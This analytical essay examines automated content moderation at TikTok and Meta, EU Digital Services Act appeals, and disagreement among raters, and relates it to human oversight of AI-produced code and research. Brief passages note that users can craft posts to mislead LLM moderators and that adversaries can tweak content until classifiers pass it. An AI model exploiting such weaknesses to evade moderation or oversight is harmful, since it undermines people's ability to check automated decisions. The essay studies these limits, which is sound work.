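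All of this assumes that the auditor can recognise an error. If moderators who re-check removals wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of about 4.4% when the true rate is 2.4%. Checking more posts won't help, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If they tend to agree with the software, they will report too few mistakes. When a post takes a minute to judge, a company can limit this problem by having several people judge it independently. That is much harder when each check takes an expert three working days, since 10,000 checks would take one person more than a century.

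### Whether outsiders could run the audit

To draw and check a fair sample, an auditor needs a complete list of the decisions and access to the posts. TikTok has both. Outsiders have the DSA's Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a "statement of reasons" for each removal or restriction. Each entry records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, according to a study of 439 million early entries by the research programme AlgoSoc.

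The database is far from complete. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 169.2 million of them in the database. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days of that half-year, and half of its entries arrived more than 17 days after the decision. TikTok's reported figures and the database still roughly agree on how much it automates, and 91% of its database entries describe full automation.

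Agreement is much worse on some other platforms. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions against users' content, but the database has 170,000. For Facebook and Instagram, the number of actions in the reports and the database matches well, but the platforms describe extensive automation in their reports and have marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X supposedly made almost all of those decisions on the day the user posted the content. They suspect that platforms produce the reports and the database entries through partly separate processes and interpret the same legal duties differently. A researcher comparing automation across platforms could get nearly opposite answers from the two sources.

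Even a complete database would not be enough for a sample audit, because the entries do not identify the posts. A researcher can count TikTok's removals but can't look at a removed post and decide whether removing it was a mistake. Sampling the posts TikTok left up is also difficult. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

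The DSA does provide two other ways to check TikTok's removals. Very large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, and researchers vetted by national regulators can request internal data. The auditors or the researchers could in principle ask TikTok for a random sample of 10,000 removals, including the posts, and judge them again. That would take about a month's work and would show whether the 97.6% figure is right.

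## Meta in 2025 and 2026: language models replace reviewers while people keep the rules

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is giving much of its reviewers' work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and says people will stay in charge of its rules. This tests the argument that people can give up most of the reviewing and still keep control. The technology is also more relevant to AI work than YouTube's 2020 software was, because companies use LLMs to write and check code.

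The change started on a small scale. In May 2025 Meta reported that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), Meta was also using them to take posts out of human review when it was "highly confident" they broke no rules, so that reviewers could focus on more doubtful ones.

In March 2026, Meta announced a larger programme, saying it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that these vendors are companies such as Accenture, whose moderators review and remove posts by hand. Meta said experts would "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" the systems, and people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled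 accounts. Meta promised to switch to the systems only where they had consistently done better than existing methods.

In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta and would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that the change would save Meta billions of dollars, and that the company mainly wanted to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said its reason was quality.

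In November, Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian called the result a "mess". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with two thirds or half of their former staff. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) describes deeper cuts, to half or a third of former staff.

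Accounts of the Financial Times report disagree about when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while heise online and Social Media Today put it at the time of the report. The later date is more likely, because Meta was only beginning to deploy the more advanced systems in March 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The screening of harmless posts did start in 2025, so some of the replaced requests may date from then. The safest reading is that Meta started in 2025 and reached half by June 2026.

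### Half of the work that software had left to people

Software already made most decisions about posts and ads on Meta's platforms when Social Media Today concluded that AI would soon make virtually all of them. The Financial Times figure is a share of human review requests, the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, and these were already a small part of all decisions.

Suppose older software settles 95 of every 100 cases and sends the other 5 to people. If LLMs take over nine tenths of the cases sent to people, the share of all cases that people review falls from 5% to 0.5%. That is a drop of only 4.5 percentage points, but it removes nine tenths of the reviewers' work.

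The cases that reached people were also unusual. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes human moderators as working mostly on edge cases and appeals, and increasingly on labelling training data. Older classifiers had trouble with satire and changing language, and Meta expects LLMs to do better. So the division of labour in which software takes the obvious cases and people take the hard ones may last only until a company thinks its software can do the hard ones too.

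Some of the replaced requests were probably easy, since Meta's LLMs were clearing plainly harmless posts from the queue in 2025, but we can't tell from the 50% figure how many were easy. At 90%, it would be much less plausible that the LLMs had taken only the easy cases.

### Meta's accuracy claim and the staff accounts

Meta says that, in its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when they enforce its rules, and find 10% more real violations. In March it advertised larger gains in some areas, such as adult sexual solicitation, where it said its AI had caught twice as much violating content as review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Companies tend to announce their best results first, so the averages are probably the better guide.

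To gauge the improvement, suppose that reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. That 90% precision is close to what Meta has reported for its removals as a whole, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the LLMs would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. Precision would rise to about 92%, but roughly one removal in twelve would still be wrong.

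There is little evidence for the claim. Infobae points out that the figures come from internal tests with no independent check, and that Meta did not describe the method, the languages covered or what counted as a mistake. Meta already has people who could judge a random sample of decisions, so it could easily publish much more.

The employees published no measurements either. They told the Guardian that the systems misunderstand context, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could reverse a decision. Both sides may be biased, since the employees have watched colleagues lose their jobs and Meta expects to save billions. Still, the employees are in a position to know about these problems, and some of what they describe is specific.

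The two accounts could both be true. Suppose that 90% of decisions are in languages where LLMs make 20% fewer mistakes than people, and 10% are in languages where they make 50% more. If people made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, the LLMs' mistakes, as a fraction of the human total, would be

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

That is exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall, with much worse service for one user in ten. I have no reason to think these are the real proportions, but they show why fewer mistakes overall doesn't disprove a complaint about particular languages.

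Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. If Meta now enforces its rules in languages where it used to do little, their speakers could see many more wrongful removals, even if the system is more accurate than a human reviewer would have been.

The employees also said that because software works so much faster than people, one fault can affect many more users. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025, which gives their claim some support. Meta noticed the bug, so at least some of its monitoring was working.

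The dispute also involves counts of account takedowns. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* gives a figure of 657 for the first half of 2026, but Infobae says that this covers all platforms in 44 countries and that Meta accounted for 514. Even 514 is a steep rise, but the group can count only the incidents it manages to document, and it may have heard about more of them as it became better known. The counts are a reason to investigate, but they can't be turned into an error rate because they don't show whether a removal was wrong or whether AI made it. Meta says, for instance, that most of the disputed removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

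### How a written policy becomes instructions to a model

The staff accounts do not contradict Meta's statement that people still write its policies. How much control this gives people depends on how a written policy becomes a decision about a post.

Neumann and colleagues describe a method called "policy-as-prompt", which doesn't need the labelled examples that older classifiers needed. A company writes its policy as instructions in ordinary language, and a general-purpose LLM applies them to posts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), a model that developers can download, takes a written policy and returns a label with an explanation. A company can change a rule by editing a sentence instead of retraining the model.

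OpenAI had proposed a similar process for GPT-4 in 2023. Policy experts would label a small set of examples, compare their labels with the model's, and clarify the policy where the two disagreed. In one respect this could give rule-writers more control, because an edited prompt applies to every decision at once, while thousands of contractors may interpret a long manual differently.

But Neumann and colleagues argue that such instructions don't bind a model the way the word "rule" suggests. LLMs don't follow instructions reliably, and users can write posts designed to mislead them. A platform's policy is also only one instruction in a "prompt stack" that the platform doesn't control, where the developer's instructions take priority over those of the companies that use the model.

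Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. This may give Meta more control over the whole system. But two models can interpret the same rule differently, so switching models can change which posts are removed even though, as Meta says, its Community Standards are staying the same.

It isn't clear how far Meta relies on policy-as-prompt. heise online mentions training on earlier human decisions, and employees described a mixture of LLMs and older algorithms that even they find opaque. Neumann and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, so they can't say how often these problems occur. They think LLMs should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, a much smaller role than Meta plans for them.

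### What reviewers tell the people who write the rules

Reviewers also help improve the policies they apply. Neumann and colleagues describe how policy specialists on a centrally run platform draft guidelines, then test and adjust them with help from moderators and subject experts. Suppose a rule bans posts that help people buy drugs, and a charity posts advice on spotting contaminated pills. A reviewer who is unsure whether the rule covers the advice can ask the policy team, which then learns that its wording has a gap. An LLM may remove the post without asking.

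A company can replace part of this feedback by having the model explain its decisions and send uncertain cases to a person, and by studying appeals. Meta says its teams review trends and watch for unexpected changes in performance. These measures should catch faults that affect many posts or make the model uncertain. They are less likely to catch an unusual case that the model gets wrong with high confidence, particularly if it leaves a harmful post up, because there is no removal to appeal. OpenAI's proposed comparison has a similar limit, since the experts can test only the examples they think to include.

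Employees who find a problem also need someone to report it to. One of the Guardian's sources tried several times to raise an issue with a moderation team before learning that the team no longer existed. This is one person's experience, but it shows how an organisation can keep the people who write its rules and still lose the channel through which they learn the effects of those rules.

I think the reply that people still set policy is correct but weaker than it sounds, because rule-writers used to learn much of what they knew about how their rules worked in practice from reviewers' ordinary work.

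### Who supplies the reference judgement

To say that an LLM makes fewer mistakes than people, Meta needs a standard for the right decision. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that before deployment it compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". The 13% figure therefore probably means that LLMs agree with these reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. If so, the claim that LLMs make fewer mistakes still depends on human judgement.

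People also supply some of the training data. According to heise online, the LLMs learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These should be better examples than first decisions, because someone had contested the outcome and a person had looked again. But they go out of date as slang changes and new kinds of scam appear, and a model that has learned a reviewer's habitual mistake will repeat it. If the test set contains the same mistake, the model's wrong answer will be scored as correct.

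Meta therefore still needs fresh human verdicts, though far fewer than when people reviewed every doubtful post. It says it will strengthen its specialised internal team. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes a wider move of this kind, from basic classification workers to specialists, and reports that Meta ended a contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work. A small group of experts could supply good reference judgements for a very large system. But according to the Guardian's sources, Meta is also losing full-time employees who handled the more complex cases. If those employees' verdicts define a correct decision, cutting their jobs saves money but will make the accuracy figures less trustworthy over time.

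These verdicts can substantially change Meta's measurements of rule-breaking. In the last quarter of 2025, its estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram (the share of views that go to such content) rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to a change in how reviewers label the samples, after improvements to their training and workflows.

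Meta now also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model has the same blind spots as the model that enforces the rules, it will tend to miss the same violations, and the platform will look cleaner than it is. People could guard against this by independently labelling part of each sample.

### Product risk reviews: a longer item at the same company

Posts are quick to judge, which is one of the main objections to using moderation as an analogue for code or research. But Meta has also automated a kind of review that is much more like checking AI-produced work. Before Meta launched a new feature or changed an algorithm, staff used to assess whether the change might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread harmful content. People did almost all of these reviews, and a product could not launch until they approved it. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents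 that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of the reviews.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies areas of risk and sets requirements, and the team itself must verify before launch that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, but a person still reviews some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those where the team wants more feedback.

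Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. If nine in ten changes are trivial, specialists could do more good by concentrating on the rest. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated effort but that the systems needed human checks. However, the internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

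The quality of the review depends heavily on who decides that a project is low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. The AI's review relies on the team's description of the product, so if the team leaves out a risk, the AI can apply every rule correctly and still approve something harmful. An auditor who only reread the questionnaire would miss the risk too. To find it, the auditor would have to examine the product, which takes much longer than looking at a post.

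This case weakens the hope that requiring approval will keep experts involved in AI-produced work. Meta's products still needed approval before launch, but Meta gave most of the approving to software. It did so without a large, regularly tested record of right and wrong decisions like the one moderation provides. A wrong approval may be discovered only months after launch, and users harmed by it may never learn that a review took place.

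A current Meta employee told NPR that the rollout was already speeding up in April and May 2025. heise online's 2026 article likewise says that Meta had begun to replace most risk assessments for new features by June 2025. Neither source gives an error rate for the automated assessments, so it is too early to say that they are worse than the human ones. Law may also have slowed the change in some places, since an internal announcement said that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

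### The restructuring that Meta cancelled

Meta's plans for the rest of its workforce went less smoothly. In August 2026 Katie Paul of Reuters described Project OT (Organization Transformation), a January plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, through layoffs and redeployment, in two waves in May and November. Hours before the first wave, Mark Zuckerberg pulled back from the plan. Meta laid off 10% of its employees the next day and cancelled its planning for the second wave.

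By then employees were in open revolt, some investors were questioning the spending, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not producing the expected productivity gains. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* says Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan because the technology fell short of expectations. That may be right, but Paul reports that Reuters could not determine what changed Zuckerberg's mind. Meta also says it never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

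So a company under pressure to cut costs can still cancel its plans, even when it is keen to automate. Meta would not name the units involved in Project OT, so it is unknown whether moderation was one of them. The cancellation doesn't seem to have protected the moderators, since employees were describing skeleton teams in the same month that the second wave would have begun. One possible reason is that Meta had years of reviewers' decisions on which to train and test a replacement, but nothing comparable for most of its other employees' work.

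## Appeals in the European Union: what a right to complain corrects

Meta's employees said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could reverse a decision. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a platform remove a post by software alone, but it gives the user a right to complain, and the platform must involve its staff in deciding the complaint. The EU is therefore a good place to test the argument that people keep oversight of automated moderation by hearing appeals.

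### One photo and two routes

The first route, under Article 20 of the DSA, is a complaint to the platform itself. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Software may help decide the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise, and the outcome may not rest "solely on the basis of automated means" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

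The second route, under Article 21, leads to an independent dispute body. There are eleven of these, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free for users, and the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. Their decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith. People who reported a post that the platform then left up can also use both routes.

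In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes went to one of these bodies about a photo that Facebook had removed. The photo showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, in line with Meta's rules. The account in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't mention whether software removed the photo, or whether the photographer complained to Meta first. If the photographer did complain to Meta, they probably had no way to point out the blurring, because the European Commission had preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or add evidence. Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made this binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and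 Instagram moderation*.

Appeals Centre Europe first checks that a dispute is within its scope, then asks the platform for the post. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without seeing it. In this case, the Centre reviewed the photo, decided that Meta had misapplied its own policy, and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

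### How many decisions users overturn

Internal complaints correct far more mistakes than the dispute bodies do. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that made them, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). An individual platform's reversal rate can be far from this average; TikTok's was 57% in September 2023.

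The Commission also reports that dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made nearly 10,300 decisions.

In 72% of those decisions, though, it never saw the content. Platforms lost 88% of the time if default decisions count as defeats, and 59% if only the 2,907 cases with a real review count. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar problem with its figures. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but 66% of its decisions on restricted content that it had expected to receive rested on missing information, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*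 by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. The higher rates partly measure how often platforms fail to reply.

The reviewed cases at Appeals Centre Europe break down as follows.

| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
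| Account suspended | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Suspended users fare worst because the Centre can seldom review their cases. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. User Rights reports that platforms' final handling of content matched its view in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. A representative of Appeals Centre Europe said in Gazeta Prawna's *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc* that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions to restore or remove content in the previous year. The Centre's own report, however, says that platforms still don't consistently tell it what they did.

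### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

As with YouTube's reinstatements in 2020, none of these percentages is the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose that a platform wrongly removes a proportion *e* of the posts it takes down, that a proportion *w* of the wrongly treated users appeal, and that a proportion *r* of the rightly treated users appeal too. If every appeal gets the correct answer, the overturn rate is

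*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

Platforms with very different error rates can have the same overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wronged users appeal, along with about 1.4% of the others, the platform receives 2,000 appeals and reverses the 600 removals that were wrong. Suppose a second platform also removes 100,000 posts, but 20,000 of them wrongly. If only 3% of its wronged users appeal, along with 1.75% of the others, it also receives 2,000 appeals and reverses 600 removals. An outsider would see a 30% overturn rate for both platforms, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes.

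Reversals can provide a minimum estimate of moderation errors. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026) reports that platforms made over nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. If that pace was typical of the DSA's first two years, users appealed roughly 0.5% of decisions and platforms reversed about 0.14%.

The dispute bodies' cases are even less representative, because some complainants choose them carefully. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram around a single football match, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre overturned Meta's decisions in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report. This is good evidence that Instagram left up some obvious abuse, but not that it gets every decision on racism wrong.

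### The mistakes that appeals miss

The DSA requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user and give reasons. If the platform leaves a harmful post up, it has no one to tell unless somebody has already reported the post. The person who posted it is happy for it to stay up, and the people it harms may never see it.

Organised groups fill part of this gap. digiQ, a Slovak digital safety association, submitted disputes about hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that platforms' filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. It made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, but knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. So a harmful post usually stays up even after someone has found it and an independent reviewer has confirmed that it breaks the rules.

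Many people with a good case also never complain, and some don't know that they can. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the platforms' external auditors found that many notices platforms send to users don't mention the dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Part of that growth came from the centre beginning to accept disputes about Instagram and account suspensions, but it still suggests that many grievances had gone unheard.

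A reviewer may also defer to the software. If someone glances at each complaint and confirms the original decision, the platform can claim that it didn't decide by automated means alone. The 30% reversal rate shows that platforms don't always do this. But *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a study by the organisation HateAid in which 24% of its internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025. Growing deference or a change in the kind of content involved could explain the fall. Arimont also asked how the Commission enforces the ban on purely automated decisions about complaints.

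The audits offer limited reassurance. In KPMG's comparison of 23 platforms and search engines, about 90% of the audit opinions on that ban were positive. Platforms did worse on the duty to tell complainants the outcome promptly, where negative opinions rose from 15% to 24%. But an auditor can confirm that staff supervise complaints without finding out whether the staff disagree with the software when they should. A better test would be to mix posts that experts know to be innocent into the complaints queue and count how many the reviewers restore.

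Auditors also leave some of the most contested areas unassessed. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that KPMG, TikTok's auditor, declined in 2026 to assess the tools TikTok's users have for reporting illegal content, because regulators were already investigating them.

### Whether appeals improve later decisions

Restoring one photo on appeal does little for the next photographer whose work is wrongly removed. Appeals amount to oversight of the system, and not just a remedy for some of its victims, only if they change how the platform makes future decisions.

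In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game and added an outside dispute process. Sullivan and colleagues report that this made the platforms' own decisions more accurate, but only under a particular fee structure. Complainants paid a fee large enough to matter, which gave them a reason not to bring weak complaints. If a complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body, so platforms could save money by deciding correctly the first time.

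The DSA kept little of this. Decisions were binding in the experiment, but the final law made them non-binding, partly from fear of privatising the courts. The law allows a small user fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so competition has pushed the fee to zero. A platform now pays even when it was right. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system rewards quantity over quality. They have worked with platforms on the subject through an industry partnership, which may bias their view, but the incentive they describe is real. The counterargument is that a fee would also deter people with good complaints, too few of whom complain already.

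The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* describes the Oversight Board as a moderation "supreme court" created and funded by Meta. The Board hears very few cases and uses them to set precedents and recommend changes to Meta's policies. Appeals Centre Europe, which began with a grant from the Board's trust, decides thousands of disputes but makes no general policy observations in its decisions.

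The Board has used this role to press Meta on automation. In 2021 it ruled on an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms that software had wrongly removed as nudity. It asked Meta to tell users when automation was used to act against their content, to let them appeal to a person, and to continually audit a representative sample of automated removals. One complaint can therefore lead to a check that also covers people who never complain, although Meta is free to reject the Board's recommendations.

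### Who would complain about code or a research finding

The photographer was unusually well placed to catch Meta's mistake, because they had been harmed by the removal, knew about it, and understood the photo better than any reviewer could. Meta did not have to do anything to produce the complaint, which identified the exact decision that needed review.

A hidden fault in AI-written code has no such complainant. It is more like a harmful post left up than an innocent post taken down, because the system has accepted something it should have rejected and nobody is notified. The appeals system mostly corrects wrongful removals, so we can learn little from it about how people would catch this kind of mistake.

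There are some partial substitutes. Users of a program will complain if it crashes, but they may not notice that it calculates something slightly wrong or exposes their data, and they can rarely trace the problem to its source. Downstream engineers, who build on the code, understand it better, but they may look closely only when something of their own stops working, perhaps months after the fault entered the program. Replicators, who repeat a study to see whether its result holds, have the expertise to challenge a wrong finding. But they can usually start only after publication, when others may already have relied on the finding, and no one will try to replicate most findings. Replicators are the most like digiQ, because they have to look for other people's mistakes and then persuade someone to act.

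The appeals system also depends on legal force. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, according to Steve Peers's *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026). There seems to be no comparable general duty to have a person hear complaints about AI-produced code or research. The nearest rule is probably Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, suggest that even a recommender system's choice of content could count as such a decision if the consequences are serious.

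That rule could protect someone whose loan application a program rejects. It would not normally help an engineer who finds a fault in a software library, or a scientist who doubts a published result, because neither is the subject of an automated decision. Unless a contract or a sector's own safety rules apply, they depend on the producer's willingness to listen.

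## Hate speech and fabricated video: how far people can judge a moderation item

Hearing a complaint does little good unless whoever hears it can tell whether it is justified. Moderators can judge nude photos quickly, but hate speech is much harder to judge, and they may have no way of telling that a war video is fabricated. Critics of the analogy are therefore only partly right to assume that moderators can usually judge complaints because posts, unlike code and research, are short and quick to assess.

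### Where the premise holds

Figures for how long a review takes are rare. In the talk that Tech Policy Press transcribed, Dave Willner, one of Facebook's first moderators, mentioned a thousand decisions a day and shifts of eight to twelve hours. That is 29 to 43 seconds per decision, without breaks. The thousand is a round number, but even if decisions took three times as long, each would take only about two minutes.

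People also largely agree about the most clear-cut categories. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* sampled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful in 2025, spread evenly over nine categories, and another 1,000 posts at random. Two researchers judged each post safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. They rated all 111 posts labelled as porn as unsafe, along with 93.7% of those labelled as nudity.

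Copies of known illegal images are easier still, since they need no new judgement. But the first judgement of an image can be hard. Willner recalled that Facebook once asked twelve employees to decide independently which images to report as child sexual abuse material. They had done this work for a year, but they agreed only about 40% of the time.

He didn't explain how he counted agreement, but he probably meant that all twelve employees agreed on 40% of the images. The figure can't be the average over pairs of employees, because even if the twelve split six against six on every image, 30 of the 66 pairs would agree, which is 45%. All twelve would agree on about 40% of the images if each person independently gave the usual answer about 93% of the time, and any two of them would then agree on about 87%. The anecdote therefore shows less disagreement than it seems to, but these were experienced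 staff judging a subject on which most people would expect no disagreement at all.

### Measured disagreement over hate speech

Raw agreement can make raters look better than they are. If two people each call 95% of posts safe, they will agree on about 90% of posts even if they choose at random. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

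Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "unsafe". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two raters in the Bluesky study agreed on 1,827 of the 2,000 posts (91.35%), with a kappa of 0.802. These figures imply that about 56% agreement would be expected by chance, and that the raters achieved about 80% of the possible agreement beyond that. That is a good result, but half of the posts were random, and most of these were presumably easy to judge, since only 27 turned out to be unsafe. If all 173 disagreements were about the other half, the labelled posts, the raters agreed on only 83% of that half.

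The average also combines categories with very different results. Bluesky's nearest category to hate speech is "intolerant", which covers discrimination against protected groups. The researchers judged only 66.7% of these posts unsafe, give or take about nine percentage points, and only 50.9% of the posts labelled "rude". Bluesky's moderators apply both labels by hand, so the gap is mostly disagreement between two groups of people.

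Missing context may explain some of the disagreement with Bluesky. About 79% of the intolerant posts and 97% of the rude ones were replies, and the researchers judged each reply without seeing the post it answered. But they agreed with Bluesky on 68% of the intolerant replies and 61% of the 23 intolerant posts that stood alone. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the replies were harder to judge. The researchers also disagreed substantially among themselves about these two categories. They attributed this partly to personal thresholds and cultural background.

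If a second group of careful people rejects a third of a platform's hate speech labels, the error rate found in a sample audit will depend heavily on who does the auditing.

### Why longer rules don't settle it

Willner thinks platforms can't remove the disagreement by writing more detailed rules, because of how people use rules. Nobody can consult a hundred-page document on hate speech for each of a thousand decisions a day, so rule writers keep it to five or six pages. Moderators read even those only a few times, form a rough idea of them, and work from memory until a manager corrects them. When the rules change, moderators take time to change their habits.

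Short rules rely on common sense that people may not share. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed specific things to remove and then called for removing anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands. Experience might correct such misunderstandings, but these jobs have high turnover. At Airbnb, where Willner later worked, outsourced safety workers stayed about nine months on average.

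Willner concludes that LLMs should do more of the classifying because they can reread the whole policy for every post. He was helping to train models for this purpose when he gave the talk, so he had some reason to emphasize human failings. Meta's claim that its LLMs make fewer mistakes than people fits his argument, but it comes from Meta's own tests.

Some of his examples, however, have little to do with remembering rules. Whether a slur is an insult depends on who says it and to whom, because members of a group sometimes reclaim words used against them. A moderator who removes the Pulitzer Prize-winning photo of a girl after a napalm attack in Vietnam may know the nudity rule perfectly but not recognise the photo. Someone who understood the rules better would make the same mistake if they didn't recognise it either.

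### Internal and external properties

*The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes internal properties, which depend only on the content, from external ones. Internal properties include whether an image contains nudity, whether a text contains hate speech and whether a joke is funny. External properties include whether a computer generated an image, whether a claim is true and whether a particular person wrote a message.

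He expects platforms to do very well at judging internal properties but to get worse at judging external ones. Someone with a copy of the platform's classifier could keep altering a post until the classifier passes it. An altered nude photo must still look like a nude photo to its audience, so as the classifier gets closer to human judgement, fewer alterations will fool it without spoiling the photo. The maker of a fake video has no such constraint, because removing every sign of fakery makes the video more useful. Eventually neither people nor classifiers can tell the video from a real one.

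The argument is convincing for nudity, but hate speech less clearly belongs in the same group. Cunningham can treat it as internal if the standard is what an average reader would say about the text alone. He accepts that readers are inconsistent, and that the same person may judge the same post differently on two occasions. But if a slur's meaning depends on who uses it, the judgment depends partly on information outside the text.

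Elsewhere in the same note he describes a related kind of message, the "contextual violation", which breaks the rules in the eyes of its intended audience but looks innocent to the average person. One example is "globalist", when the audience understands it to mean "Jewish". Another comes from Facebook Marketplace, which bans gun sales. Sellers began to list gun cases, and buyers understood that the case stood for a gun. When Facebook banned gun cases, sellers listed gun stickers.

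Cunningham expects more of these messages as software gets better at catching plain violations. A platform could respond by telling reviewers about a post's audience or by giving the post to reviewers who know the community. He suspects platforms often won't, because doing so is complicated and removing words that look harmless can embarrass them.

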